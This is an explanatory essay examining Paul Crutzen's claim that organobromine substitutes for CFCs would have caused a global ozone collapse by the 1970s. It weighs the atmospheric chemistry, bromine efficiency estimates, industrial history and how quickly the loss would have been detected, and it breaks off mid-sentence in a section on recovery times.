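# Paul Crutzen's bromine counterfactual: ozone-layer luck and unforeseen technological risk

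## Crutzen's claim and the ozone chemistry behind it

Paul Crutzen (1933–2021) was a Dutch atmospheric chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland for work on how ozone forms and breaks down. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), he argued that humanity had come through the damage to the ozone layer partly by luck. Most of that damage came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Crutzen thought that if industry had developed organobromine compounds (carbon compounds containing bromine) instead of CFCs, ozone would have collapsed over the whole planet by the 1970s, probably before scientists could identify the cause.

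Writers on existential risk have since cited the example, usually in a sentence or two. It combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence: how dangerous bromine is to ozone, how likely industry was to use it in bulk, and what to learn from a disaster that did not happen. The evidence is strongest on the first question, which is about chemistry.

Crutzen reprinted the passage in Crutzen and Brauch's *Paul J. Crutzen* (2016), under the heading "And Things Could Have Been Much Worse". There he calls the bromine case a "nightmarish thought" and describes its outcome as "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s". The phrase "everywhere and at all seasons" is a chemical prediction that requires some background to understand.

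### How chlorine reaches ozone and destroys it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O3) instead of the usual two. The atmosphere contains little of it. Most lies in the stratosphere, between roughly 10 and 50 km up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1995) announcing the prize called the ozone layer "the Achilles heel of the biosphere".

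CFCs looked like ideal industrial chemicals because they were barely toxic and hardly reacted with anything. In the 1960s and 1970s, more than two-thirds of world production went into aerosol cans for products such as deodorant and shaving cream, according to Karim Ahmed's preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001). But their stability was also a problem, because CFCs resist the three processes that remove most gases from the lower atmosphere: breakup by sunlight, washing out by rain, and oxidation. Rowland's Nobel lecture traces his work with Molina to the British scientist James Lovelock's discovery that the air held about as much CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, as manufacturers had ever made. Lovelock and his colleagues saw "no conceivable hazard" in this, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*.

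In 1974 Molina and Rowland worked out that CFC molecules drift up into the stratosphere, where the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. Other chemists already suspected that chlorine would destroy ozone if it got there, and some were looking for man-made sources. Crutzen, who had missed the CFCs, later said that he had been looking into DDT and other pesticides, and that the exhaust of space shuttle boosters was another possible source, though a small one.

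A chlorine atom destroys ozone in two steps:

- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- ClO + O → Cl + O2

In the first step, the chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO meets a loose oxygen atom, one of many that sunlight steadily produces by splitting oxygen and ozone molecules. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine comes free. The net result is O3 + O → 2 O2. Chemists call this a catalytic cycle because the chlorine is not used up. A single chlorine atom can go through the cycle thousands of times, so a trace gas can affect a whole layer of the atmosphere. Such cycles were already known by 1974. David Bates and Marcel Nicolet had described them at higher altitudes for fragments of water molecules, and Crutzen had made his name in 1970 by showing that nitrogen oxides destroy stratospheric ozone in a similar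 way.

### Why most chlorine is harmless most of the time

Two other reactions interrupt the cycle. A chlorine atom that meets methane ends up in hydrogen chloride, and ClO that meets nitrogen dioxide ends up in chlorine nitrate:

- Cl + CH4 → HCl + CH3
- ClO + NO2 + M → ClONO2 + M

(M stands for any molecule that carries off the surplus energy.) HCl and ClONO2 are reservoir gases, which hold chlorine in a form that does not react with ozone. *Twenty Questions* (2022), a guide to ozone science on the website of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, lists them as typically the most abundant chlorine gases that form in the stratosphere. Crutzen compared the chlorine oxides and the nitrogen oxides to two Mafia families who fight each other, "to the advantage of ozone".

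So for most of the year, over most of the world, the bulk of the chlorine from CFCs sits idle. The exception is the polar stratosphere at the end of winter, and it took chemists some time to see why. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that the two reservoir gases, which hardly touch each other as gases, react on the surfaces of ice particles in very cold stratospheric clouds:

- HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3
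- Cl2 + sunlight → 2 Cl

The winter clouds turn harmless chlorine into Cl2, and the first spring sunlight splits the Cl2 into atoms. The *Award ceremony speech* for the 1995 prize credited the explanation of the ozone hole mainly to Solomon's research.

Crutzen supplied another part of the answer. In early 1986, he was flying home to Germany from a workshop in Boulder, dissatisfied with the chemistry he had heard there, when he asked himself what would happen if the nitrogen oxides disappeared from the air. During the long polar night, they turn into nitric acid. Within about a week of hearing the idea, Frank Arnold of the Max Planck Institute for Nuclear Physics had shown that nitric acid and water freeze together into solid particles below about 200 K (−73 °C), about 10 degrees warmer than the temperature at which plain ice forms. Once the nitrogen is in the particles, no nitrogen dioxide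 remains to convert ClO back into chlorine nitrate, so the chlorine stays active. The particles also provide more surface for the reactions that release chlorine. Brian Toon, Richard Turco and their co-workers reached the same idea independently.

One gap remained. The ordinary cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, and the low spring sun makes few of them in the lower polar stratosphere. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina proposed a cycle that does without them:

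- 2 × (Cl + O3 → ClO + O2)
- ClO + ClO + M → Cl2O2 + M
- Cl2O2 + sunlight → 2 Cl + O2

The net result is 2 O3 → 3 O2. The middle step matters most because it requires two ClO molecules to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the ClO concentration. By the time of Crutzen's lecture, the stratosphere held more than five times its natural amount of chlorine. If ClO had risen only in proportion to total chlorine, this step would have run about twenty-five times as fast as in a natural atmosphere. ClO would have risen more than that, because the release of chlorine on particle surfaces also increases faster than in proportion to the chlorine present. Crutzen called the result a "man-made chemical instability".

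Atmospheric measurements support this mechanism, as do laboratory work and inference. James Anderson's group at Harvard flew instruments through the cold polar air and found much higher levels of ClO where ozone was falling fast.

### What changes with bromine

The Antarctic ozone hole is limited in space and time because it depends on the surfaces of polar clouds, which form only where and when it is cold enough. Crutzen argued that ozone loss from bromine would not have these limits. Ordinary reactions among gases in sunlight keep most stratospheric bromine in its active forms all the time, so it doesn't need polar clouds.

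Bromine's reservoir gases, hydrogen bromide and bromine nitrate, hold it poorly because sunlight easily splits both, according to the teaching notes *Halogen Catalysis of Ozone Degradation*. Bromine atoms also do not react readily with methane, whereas that reaction inactivates much of the chlorine. Fluorine is at the opposite extreme. According to the same notes, its reservoir gas, hydrogen fluoride, is so stable that fluorine has virtually no effect on ozone. Chlorine falls in between, with most of it held in reservoir gases that can still release it.

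Crutzen concluded from this that bromine is "almost a hundred times more dangerous for ozone than chlorine", atom for atom. He took the figure from a 1975 paper by Wofsy, McElroy and Yung, *The Chemistry of Atmospheric Bromine*. The teaching notes give a range of 10 to 100. In current ozone assessments, this ratio is called the bromine efficiency factor, or alpha, and its value is somewhat below Crutzen's.

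Much of bromine's per-atom advantage over chlorine in destroying ozone arises because chlorine is mostly inactive, so the ratio should be smaller in the polar spring, when chlorine is active too. The ratio also doesn't measure how much bromine would have reached the stratosphere. Crutzen's claim that ozone loss would have occurred "everywhere and at all seasons" follows fairly directly from the chemistry, but the loss would have been "catastrophic" only with large quantities of a bromine compound durable enough to reach the stratosphere.

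### Two counterfactuals in one sentence

Most people who repeat the claim mention only the industrial version, in which chemical companies develop organobromine compounds instead of CFCs. Crutzen also wrote that the same thing would have happened if "chlorine chemistry had behaved more like that of bromine".

These two thought experiments are open to different objections. The industrial one is a claim about history, so someone could accept all of the chemistry above and still reject it by arguing that bromine compounds would have made bad refrigerants or cost too much for shaving cream. Those objections don't apply to the chlorine version, in which industry makes the same CFCs in the same amounts and sells them for the same purposes. The only difference is that chlorine's reservoir compounds release reactive chlorine more readily.

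Chlorine could not have behaved differently, since physics fixes its chemistry, but the luck in question concerns what people knew. The chemists who introduced CFCs around 1930 did not know how chlorine would behave in the stratosphere, and they did not choose it for the stability of hydrogen chloride at 20 km. For all they knew, it might have behaved as bromine does. This version of the argument gives no probability, because nobody can say how often chlorine "might have" turned out otherwise. It therefore shows that ignorance left people exposed, but not how near they came to disaster.

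Crutzen repeated the claim in an interview, *Paul Crutzen*, for a book of conversations by a scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The interview took place around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks. Much of the wording is the same as in the reprinted lecture, including the remark that nobody had given thought to the release of chlorine and bromine before 1974. But Crutzen dropped the second version of the claim and kept only the industrial counterfactual. He also left out the lecture's "probably" when he said the loss would have come before chemists had the knowledge and instruments to deal with it, which makes the claim slightly stronger.

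He had also returned to the theme in a lecture at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the abstract, catalogued under *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* (1997), he would argue that humanity had been "very lucky" and had escaped something "far worse". The abstract does not mention bromine, so it is evidence only of how much weight he put on luck.

### Farman's measurements and Crutzen's advice

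Just before the bromine passage, Crutzen describes a different piece of luck, one that actually happened. Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring the ozone above their station at Halley Bay since the International Geophysical Year of the late 1950s, which was dull work in a harsh place. In 1985 they reported that October ozone had been falling by an average of more than 3% a year since the second half of the 1970s, a rate that would remove a quarter of it within ten years.

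Nobody had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The 1974 theory concerned reactions among gases in the upper stratosphere. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026), the discovery came as a shock and sent researchers looking for chlorine reactions on surfaces. Three years before Farman's paper, the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued CFC production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7%, and public interest had faded. Farman's team wrongly attributed the loss to reactions between chlorine and nitrogen oxides, but their plot of falling ozone against rising CFCs showed a match that was hard to ignore.

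Crutzen thought that if they had given up, the discovery might have come much later and governments would have felt far less urgency about phasing out CFCs. He saw a substantial risk that a second hole would then have opened over the high northern latitudes. He also said in the interview that if most atmospheric scientists had kept working on Los Angeles smog, their field's first practical problem, they might have discovered the destruction of stratospheric ozone "too late".

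Crutzen concluded that we should be on guard for the consequences of releasing new products into the environment and keep monitoring the composition of the stratosphere. His story supports monitoring better than it supports being on guard. Being on guard about a product requires some idea of where the harm might appear, and by his account nobody had one before 1974. Farman's instruments detected the ozone loss even though his team had the wrong explanation for it.

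Continued monitoring of the ozone layer is now in some doubt. The United Nations warned in 2022 that several satellite instruments, including ones that track reactive chlorine, were due to retire within a few years, and that without replacements scientists would find it harder to explain changes in the layer. The layer itself is doing better. The World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. That same month, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported the organization's warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

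## Could bromine compounds have replaced CFCs and destroyed ozone everywhere?

The American journalist Bradford Plumer made Crutzen's industrial counterfactual more specific. He wrote in *The New Republic* that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, happened to use chlorine instead of bromine, and that "as far as anyone could tell, the two elements were interchangeable". Because bromine is 45 times as effective at destroying ozone, he added, using it could have spread the ozone hole over the globe by the 1970s. Kevin Drum repeated the story in *Mother Jones* in 2010. He called DuPont's choice a "chance decision" and compared the story to that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a computer error.

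If Plumer was right, the ozone layer had about an even chance of escaping destruction. Two materials would have served the same purpose, but one would have destroyed the ozone layer, and nobody who made or bought them could have known which.

Drum added a footnote that undermines much of this, after a commenter, Daryl Cobranchi, pointed out that DuPont used chlorine because it was cheaper than bromine. Drum accepted this and said the luck lay in the price rather than in DuPont's decision. That changes the odds a good deal, because chlorine would be cheaper every time history ran again, since seawater contains about 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight.

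Plumer had told the story before, in The New Republic's *What The Ozone Scare Can--and Can't--teach Us*, where he called bromine-based fluorocarbons "a comparable substance". Immediately afterwards, he cited a 2009 NASA result that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have vanished by 2065 without a treaty. That figure comes from a simulation of unregulated CFCs and other real chemicals, not of a switch to bromine, so it doesn't support the bromine story, though a reader could easily think it does. It is still a useful benchmark for the effects of such a switch.

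### How many chlorine atoms is one bromine atom worth?

Plumer credited the figure of 45 to Crutzen, whose lecture has "almost a hundred". Current estimates of the bromine efficiency factor fall between the two. As a formula:

alpha = (ozone lost per added bromine atom) ÷ (ozone lost per added chlorine atom)

*Reformulating the bromine alpha factor and equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Klobas, Weisenstein and colleagues, 2020) gives 60 to 65 as the usual estimate of the global average alpha factor. The paper's own model, with updated reaction rates, produced 74 for the 2006 atmosphere and, outside the polar regions, 70 for 1980 and 76 for 2000.

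They got these numbers by running the model with and without a small extra dose of each element. The chlorine dose was 260 parts per trillion (ppt) of a copy of CFC-11, and the bromine dose was 2.6 ppt of CFBr3, the same molecule with bromine in place of chlorine. Both doses removed less than 1% of the ozone.

Read literally, Crutzen's counterfactual calls for CFBr3. Klobas and colleagues assumed that it breaks down at the same rate as CFC-11, so that bromine and chlorine would reach the same places in known amounts. This is the right way to compare the two elements atom for atom, but it leaves out how soon real CFBr3 would break down. They also studied a trace of bromine in chlorine-rich air, which is a poor guide to air full of bromine.

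The second problem matters because bromine gets part of its strength from chlorine. One of its most important cycles needs both elements:

- Br + O3 → BrO + O2
- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O2

Like the Molinas' chlorine cycle, this one needs no free oxygen atoms. *Kinetics of the BrO + ClO reaction and implications for stratospheric ozone* reported the first direct measurements of the rate of the third step, in which BrO reacts with ClO. With about 20 ppt of bromine in the stratosphere, that reaction could account for a large fraction of the springtime ozone loss over Antarctica. Where there is less ClO, each BrO molecule has fewer ClO molecules to react with.

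Alpha falls as bromine's share rises. *Bromine-chlorine coupling in the Antarctic ozone hole* (Danilin, Sze and colleagues, 1996) found values from 33 to 55 inside the ozone hole, with the lower ones at higher bromine. Klobas and colleagues found the same trend outside the polar regions, but only over a narrow range, with at most one bromine atom to about 108 chlorine atoms. If bromine had replaced the chlorine in CFCs atom for atom, the ratio of bromine to chlorine in the early 1970s would have been close to one to one, since natural gases supply only about 500 ppt of chlorine.

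Other cycles would have made up some of the difference. BrO also reacts with HO2, a radical derived from water vapour, and Klobas and colleagues list this among the main routes outside the polar regions. Two BrO molecules can also react with each other, freeing both bromine atoms. The rate of this reaction rises with the square of the BrO concentration, so it would matter far more in a bromine-rich stratosphere than in the real one. Sixty is a reasonable working value for alpha, but the true figure for such an atmosphere could be half or double that.

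### Most bromine compounds break down sooner

Carbon's bond with bromine is weaker than its bond with chlorine, so lower-energy ultraviolet light can break it. Unlike a CFC, a molecule with two bromine atoms can break up in the sunlight near the ground, where rain then washes out much of the bromine. Bromine's weak bonds keep it active in the stratosphere, but they also stop many of its compounds from accumulating in the air below.

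The table gives rounded modern values for two CFCs and three bromine compounds. The ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone loss that a kilogram of a gas causes, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11.

| Gas | Formula | Boiling point | Atmospheric lifetime | ODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CFCl3 | 24 °C | 52 years | 1 |
| CFC-12 | CF2Cl2 | −30 °C | 102 years | about 0.75 |
| Halon-1301 | CF3Br | −58 °C | 72 years | about 17 |
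| Halon-1211 | CF2ClBr | −4 °C | 16 years | about 7 |
| Halon-1202 | CF2Br2 | 23 °C | about 2.5 years | about 1.7 |

Boiling points rule out simply replacing the chlorine in each CFC with bromine. CFC-12 boils at −30 °C, which makes it suitable for kitchen refrigerators and as a propellant in deodorant cans. CF2Br2, the same molecule with bromine in place of chlorine, boils at about room temperature and would be useless as a propellant on a cool day. Its boiling point is closer to that of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow foams. Halon-1211 is a closer match for CFC-12, and blending it with halon-1301 would bring the boiling point closer still. Bromine compounds could therefore probably have covered much of the same range of uses, but with different molecules that mostly carry one bromine atom each.

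The ODPs are also lower than an alpha of 60 might suggest. Halon-1301 has one bromine atom, which destroys about as much ozone as 60 chlorine atoms, while CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms. That gives a ratio of 20 per molecule, which differences in weight, lifetime and speed of release bring to about 17 per kilogram. CF2Br2, the bromine counterpart of CFC-12, has twice as much bromine per molecule as halon-1301, but its short lifetime cuts its ODP to about a tenth of halon-1301's. It is therefore only about twice as harmful to ozone per kilogram as CFC-12.

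That comparison slightly understates the relative harm of CF2Br2 in the 1970s, because an ODP measures the damage a gas does over its whole life. CFC-12 had done hardly any of its damage by then, whereas a short-lived gas like CF2Br2 does its damage early. Testing Crutzen's date therefore requires estimating how much bromine would have been in the air at the time.

### A rough estimate for 1972

Around 1972 the air contained roughly 70 ppt of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms per molecule, and 140 ppt of CFC-12, which has two. Together they carried 3 × 70 + 2 × 140 = 490 ppt of chlorine.

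Scientists combine the two elements into a measure called equivalent chlorine, which is chlorine plus alpha times bromine. *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers* (Daniel, Reimann and colleagues, 2022) uses a refined version of this measure as a proxy for ozone depletion. If all those chlorine atoms had been bromine, then with an alpha of 60 they would have contributed 490 × 60 parts per trillion, or about 29 parts per billion (ppb), of equivalent chlorine. Natural gases add about 1 ppb, for a total of about 30 ppb.

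This assumes that the bromine compounds would have lasted as long as the CFCs. To correct for lifetime, suppose that emissions E grow by a fraction g each year and that a gas has a lifetime τ. The amount in the air, B, ends up growing at the same rate g, and emissions have to supply both the growth and the decay:

E = B × (g + 1/τ), so B = E ÷ (g + 1/τ)

CFC emissions grew by about 10% a year in the 1960s. At that rate, the formula implies that 84% of all the CFC-11 ever released would still have been in the air, which fits Lovelock's finding, Rowland's starting point. The share would be 88% for halon-1301, 62% for halon-1211 and only 20% for CF2Br2, so if Lovelock had looked for CF2Br2 instead, he would have found most of it missing.

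The next table applies the correction to three possible sets of substitutes, assuming that each set's emissions contained as many molecules as actual CFC emissions did. The last set assumes that CFBr3 has the same lifetime as CF2Br2, which is probably too long.

| Case | Bromine from the substitutes (ppt) | Equivalent chlorine (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Bromine for chlorine, with CFC lifetimes | 490 | 30 |
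| Halon-1301 for both CFCs | 210 | 13–14 |
| Halon-1211 for CFC-12, CF2Br2 for CFC-11 | 130 | 9 |
| Exact twins: CF2Br2 and CFBr3 | 110 | 8 |
| Real atmosphere at its 1990s peak | – | just under 5 |

Even the mildest version of the counterfactual reaches more than one and a half times the real peak, twenty years earlier. But the lifetime correction cuts the total by between half and three-quarters, and whether ozone would have collapsed depends on that reduction.

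### Comparison with the "world avoided"

The best available guide to what such levels do to ozone is the simulation behind Plumer's NASA figure. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) models a future in which governments never regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3% a year. In the model, chemistry, sunlight and winds all affect one another, so a loss of ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its circulation, which in turn changes the ozone.

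The simulated world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses eventually last all year. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. This happens because air rises faster, which cools the region enough to start the same surface reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin more than double in the northern mid-latitudes.

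The 3% growth rate gives a rough idea of the halogen levels behind these losses. Man-made gases supplied about 3.5 ppb of equivalent chlorine in 1990. If that amount grew by 3% a year, the total, including the natural 1 ppb, would reach between 9 and 10 ppb in 2020 and about 33 ppb in 2065.

The uncorrected bromine estimate of 30 ppb is close to the 2065 level. On those numbers Crutzen's "catastrophic ozone hole everywhere" looks about right, with a lag of a few years while air from the ground rises into the stratosphere. The corrected estimates of 8 to 14 ppb are nearer to the 2020 level, at which the simulation had lost 17% of global ozone. That loss would not have destroyed the ozone layer, but it would have been far larger than the real drop in the global average, which was never much more than about 5%.

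The correction delays Crutzen's date by ten or fifteen years, but his prediction of a global collapse still holds if growth continues. At 10% growth a year, emissions double about every seven years. If nobody had slowed production, the atmosphere would have reached the simulation's 2065 level in the early 1980s with halon-1301, and in the late 1980s with the exact bromine counterparts of CFCs.

These figures depend heavily on alpha, and an alpha of 30 would roughly halve them. Klobas and colleagues measured alpha from ozone losses of under 1%, with the winds held fixed, so it probably would not hold exactly when most of the ozone is gone. The tropical collapse in the simulation came from chlorine reactions on cold particles. Bromine can destroy ozone without such particles, so it might have thinned tropical ozone earlier and more gradually.

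### Was bromine ever a serious candidate?

All of this assumes that the world would have bought as many molecules of the bromine compounds as it did of CFCs, and the industrial history makes that hard to believe.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer and chemist working for General Motors, developed the first CFC refrigerants with Albert Henne and Robert McNary from 1928. Refrigerators then ran on gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people or catch fire. Midgley's group searched the periodic table for elements that form compounds volatile enough for refrigeration, yet stable and not too toxic. Bromine was one of the eight they found. But they also noticed that the lighter elements in a column of the table tend to be less toxic than the heavier ones, which favored fluorine and chlorine over bromine.

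Bromine was on the list, so Plumer's story is partly true. But Midgley's group had reasons to prefer chlorine, and they could not easily have chosen bromine instead. Their reasons were safety and volatility rather than ozone, so it was still luck of a kind that they chose the element less dangerous to the stratosphere.

Bromine supply was less of an obstacle than the price suggests, because industry could get bromine in bulk when it had a good enough reason to pay for it. Midgley had earlier invented leaded petrol, which needed a bromine compound to keep lead from building up in engines. By the 1930s, demand was large enough for a plant in North Carolina to extract bromine from seawater.

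In 1974 the world made about 800,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Replacing every chlorine atom in them with bromine would have required about 1.2 million tonnes of bromine a year, roughly four times what the world then produced. Compounds with one bromine atom per molecule would have needed about half a million tonnes. The sea holds more than enough bromine, but extracting each tonne takes at least 15,000 tonnes of seawater. Manufacturers had little reason to use bromine in products such as shaving cream when chlorine worked and cost less.

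Companies did make some bromine compounds, called halons, but sold them mainly for putting out fires, because bromine interrupts the chain of reactions in a flame much better than chlorine does. Halon-1301 went into aircraft and computer rooms, and halon-1211 into hand-held extinguishers. Halon-1301 also had a small market as a refrigerant for very low temperatures, so the idea of a bromine refrigerant wasn't absurd. Neither halon has reached 5 ppt in the air, whereas CFC-12 passed 500 ppt. The aviation industry still finds halon-1301 hard to give up, and its continued use in civil aircraft was on the agenda of the July 2026 treaty talks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

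Methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, is another case where bromine was useful enough for buyers to pay for it. It lasts less than a year in the air but still affects the ozone layer. Daniel and colleagues calculate that ending its remaining use on traded goods, which the treaty does not control, would return equivalent chlorine to its 1980 level about two years sooner.

A complete switch to bromine was therefore unlikely, but a partial one could have done serious damage. If halon-1301, or something equally durable, had taken a tenth of the CFC market, perhaps in products where it worked a little better, then by the same arithmetic it would have added about 1.2 ppb of equivalent chlorine by 1972. That is about two and a half times the chlorine in all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air at the time.

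## Would the loss have been noticed and stopped in time?

Crutzen's claim also depends on scientists responding too slowly. He cited the lack of concern before 1974 and said his field might have kept to studying smog. He himself took up stratospheric ozone because its chemistry looked simpler than that of the lower atmosphere, and he said in the interview *Paul Crutzen* that he did so "without the slightest idea of what lay ahead".

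To stop an ozone loss on purpose, people have to notice that ozone is falling, find the cause, and get enough countries to agree to give up the product. Molina and Rowland explained the danger of CFCs in 1974, eleven years before Farman's team reported the Antarctic loss, and governments signed a treaty two years after that report. With bromine, the loss would probably have come before the explanation, and chemists would have had to work backwards from it.

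### Noticing that ozone was falling

By the 1970s scientists had been measuring ozone for half a century. The Oxford physicist Gordon Dobson built his first instrument in 1924. It measured the total ozone overhead by comparing sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. As Dobson recalled in *Forty Years' Research on Atmospheric Ozone at Oxford* (1968), he had instruments at several European stations by 1926, and about a hundred of a later design were in use worldwide by 1966. NOAA dates the global network to 1957, the start of the International Geophysical Year. The longest continuous record, from Arosa in the Swiss Alps, goes back to 1925.

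Dobson's early ozone measurements used a tube of chlorine and bromine vapour to filter out unwanted light. Oxford's chemists had assured him that the two elements formed no compound, but they did, and he had been using it all along without knowing.

If industry had sold as many molecules of bromine compounds as it did of CFCs, as the estimates above assume, equivalent chlorine would have passed its actual 1990s peak some time in the 1960s. At that peak, the world had lost about 5% of its ozone. A loss of that size is easy to overlook because ozone varies a great deal with the weather and the season, as Dobson found, so only averages over several years would have shown it. But by some point in the 1970s the loss would have reached about 17%, and most stations would almost certainly have detected it.

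A worldwide loss would also have been easier to believe than the Antarctic one. Farman first suspected his instrument when he got very low readings at Halley Bay, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*. He had readings from only one station. If readings had fallen at dozens of stations together, a faulty instrument would not have been a plausible explanation for long.

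In one respect bromine would have made the loss harder to notice. Around the 1950s, just as the global network of ozone stations was starting up, equivalent chlorine would have reached about 2 ppb, roughly the level at which Antarctic ozone actually began to fall. Many stations would therefore have had no measurements from before the loss to compare with, and Arosa would have been one of the few that did. Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) describes how Dobson expected ozone at Halley Bay to peak in early spring, as it does on Spitsbergen in the Arctic, but found that it stayed low until the middle of the season. Dobson correctly attributed this to winds that circle the pole and keep out ozone-rich air. In a bromine world he might well have explained a chemical loss the same way.

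### Finding the cause

Dobson's instruments would have shown how much ozone was missing, but not what had destroyed it. To link the loss to refrigerators and spray cans, chemists needed to know that a small amount of the right substance can destroy ozone catalytically, that an inert gas can carry such a substance up to the stratosphere, and that a gas of this kind was building up in the air. In reality, they learned all this between 1970 and 1974.

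Crutzen's 1970 paper dealt with nitrogen oxides. He saw its practical importance when he read the report of an American conference where experts had concluded that nitrogen oxides could not affect stratospheric ozone. He concluded that ozone was in danger from the report's figures for the expected emissions of the planned supersonic airliners. Harold Johnston at Berkeley independently published the same conclusion in 1971. Representatives of Concorde's makers visited Crutzen and were "very sceptical", but the United States, France and Britain started major research programmes. The dispute probably helped the science more than it hurt the aircraft. Congress stopped funding the American airliner in 1971, most likely for economic reasons according to Crutzen. Johnston told AIP that Congress made the decision before he finished his study (*Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to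 Atmospheric Scientists*, 1995).

Also in 1971, Crutzen proposed that nitrous oxide, a largely inert gas from soils and oceans, drifts up to the stratosphere and breaks down into nitrogen oxides. The atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone told AIP that nobody before Crutzen had realized that reactive chemicals could reach the stratosphere in an inert form. CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere in the same way, and durable organobromine compounds would have carried bromine.

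Lovelock supplied the evidence that such gases were accumulating, using a detector he had invented and took on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971. The detector would also have worked if industry had used bromine compounds instead, since Rowland later used the same technique to find sixteen chlorine and bromine compounds in remote air south of New Zealand. Rowland heard of Lovelock's results at a meeting in January 1972. He and Molina began work in 1973 and had a paper ready to circulate by early 1974. Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had already worked out the chlorine cycle, but they were thinking of chlorine from volcanoes and the space shuttle.

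This could easily have taken longer. In their joint lecture, Rowland and Molina said that other groups had asked the same question about CFCs and decided there was nothing to worry about. Bromine did not get similar attention until 1975, when Wofsy, McElroy and Yung published *The chemistry of atmospheric bromine*. They estimated that the roughly 10 ppt of bromine then in the stratosphere had reduced global ozone by about 0.3%, and they considered how much more ozone might be lost if farmers kept using methyl bromide as a fumigant. Only in 1980 did Yung, Pinto and colleagues, in *Atmospheric bromine and ozone perturbations in the lower stratosphere*, identify bromine's joint cycle with chlorine as an efficient destroyer of ozone.

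A visible loss would presumably have brought more money and people into the field sooner. Researchers would also have had several wrong explanations to pursue, including the sun, the weather and nuclear tests. Even in 1985, when the CFC theory was eleven years old, researchers argued over whether the Antarctic hole was natural, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. They settled the question within a few years partly because, as AIP notes, a large community of atmospheric scientists was by then ready to work on it. That community owed much of its growth to the disputes over aircraft and CFCs, and it hardly existed in 1965.

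How much of this was luck depends partly on whether industry can get far ahead of science. In *Is this true?*, an online discussion of whether earlier use of CFCs would have ended most life, one commenter imagined people using CFCs from 1800. The Victorians might have noticed the rise in ultraviolet light, but nobody discovered the ozone layer until 1913, and understanding how CFCs destroy it was far beyond Victorian chemistry. Another commenter replied, in effect, that industry and science develop together. Mass use of CFCs required a rich economy with advanced chemistry, and the same growth was already producing pollution, scientists who studied it, and an environmental movement.

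That reply is the more convincing of the two, but it only rules out a gap of about a century, and Crutzen's scenario needs a gap of about ten years.

The table compares the real dates with rough estimates for a bromine world. The ranges cover the different sets of substitutes and allow a few years for the gases to reach the stratosphere.

| Date | Real world | Global ozone loss in a bromine world |
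|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Global measuring network starts | Small, perhaps visible in Antarctica |
| 1970–71 | Crutzen and Johnston warn about nitrogen oxides | 5–15% |
| 1974–75 | CFC warning, first bromine study | 10–25% |
| 1985–87 | Ozone hole, Montreal Protocol | A third to two-thirds, if production had kept growing |

On these figures, Crutzen was probably too pessimistic about noticing the loss, since observers could have seen it by the early 1970s. His pessimism about finding the cause was more justified. Chemists might have found it by the mid-1970s, give or take several years, but serious damage would already have been under way.

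### Agreeing to stop

The 1974 paper got little response at first. Molina later said this was unsurprising, since it concerned an invisible gas, an invisible layer and invisible rays. Newspapers took up the story that autumn because of the link to spray cans, and Congress held hearings in December. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences had to delay its report by about six months after Rowland and Molina themselves realized that chlorine nitrate mattered more than they had assumed. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays from 1978. World CFC production stayed at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990, according to AIP, because other uses grew.

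The Antarctic hole changed the politics of ozone protection. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, point out that governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 while scientists were still debating what had caused the hole. A loss over populated countries would surely have created at least as much urgency. Manufacturers could also have switched to CFCs, which do most of the same jobs and harm ozone far less.

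But even a quick response might have come late. If production of the bromine compounds had levelled off in 1974, as CFC production did, and stopped completely in 1980, the same arithmetic gives a peak in equivalent chlorine of 11 to 25 ppb, depending on the compounds. The "world avoided" simulation reaches such levels between the late 2020s and the mid-2050s, so the loss would have been about a fifth of global ozone in the mildest case and much more in the worst.

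### How long recovery would take

Sunlight makes new ozone all the time, so recovery depends mainly on how long the gases last. Once emissions stop, a gas with lifetime τ falls to 1/F of its starting amount after a time

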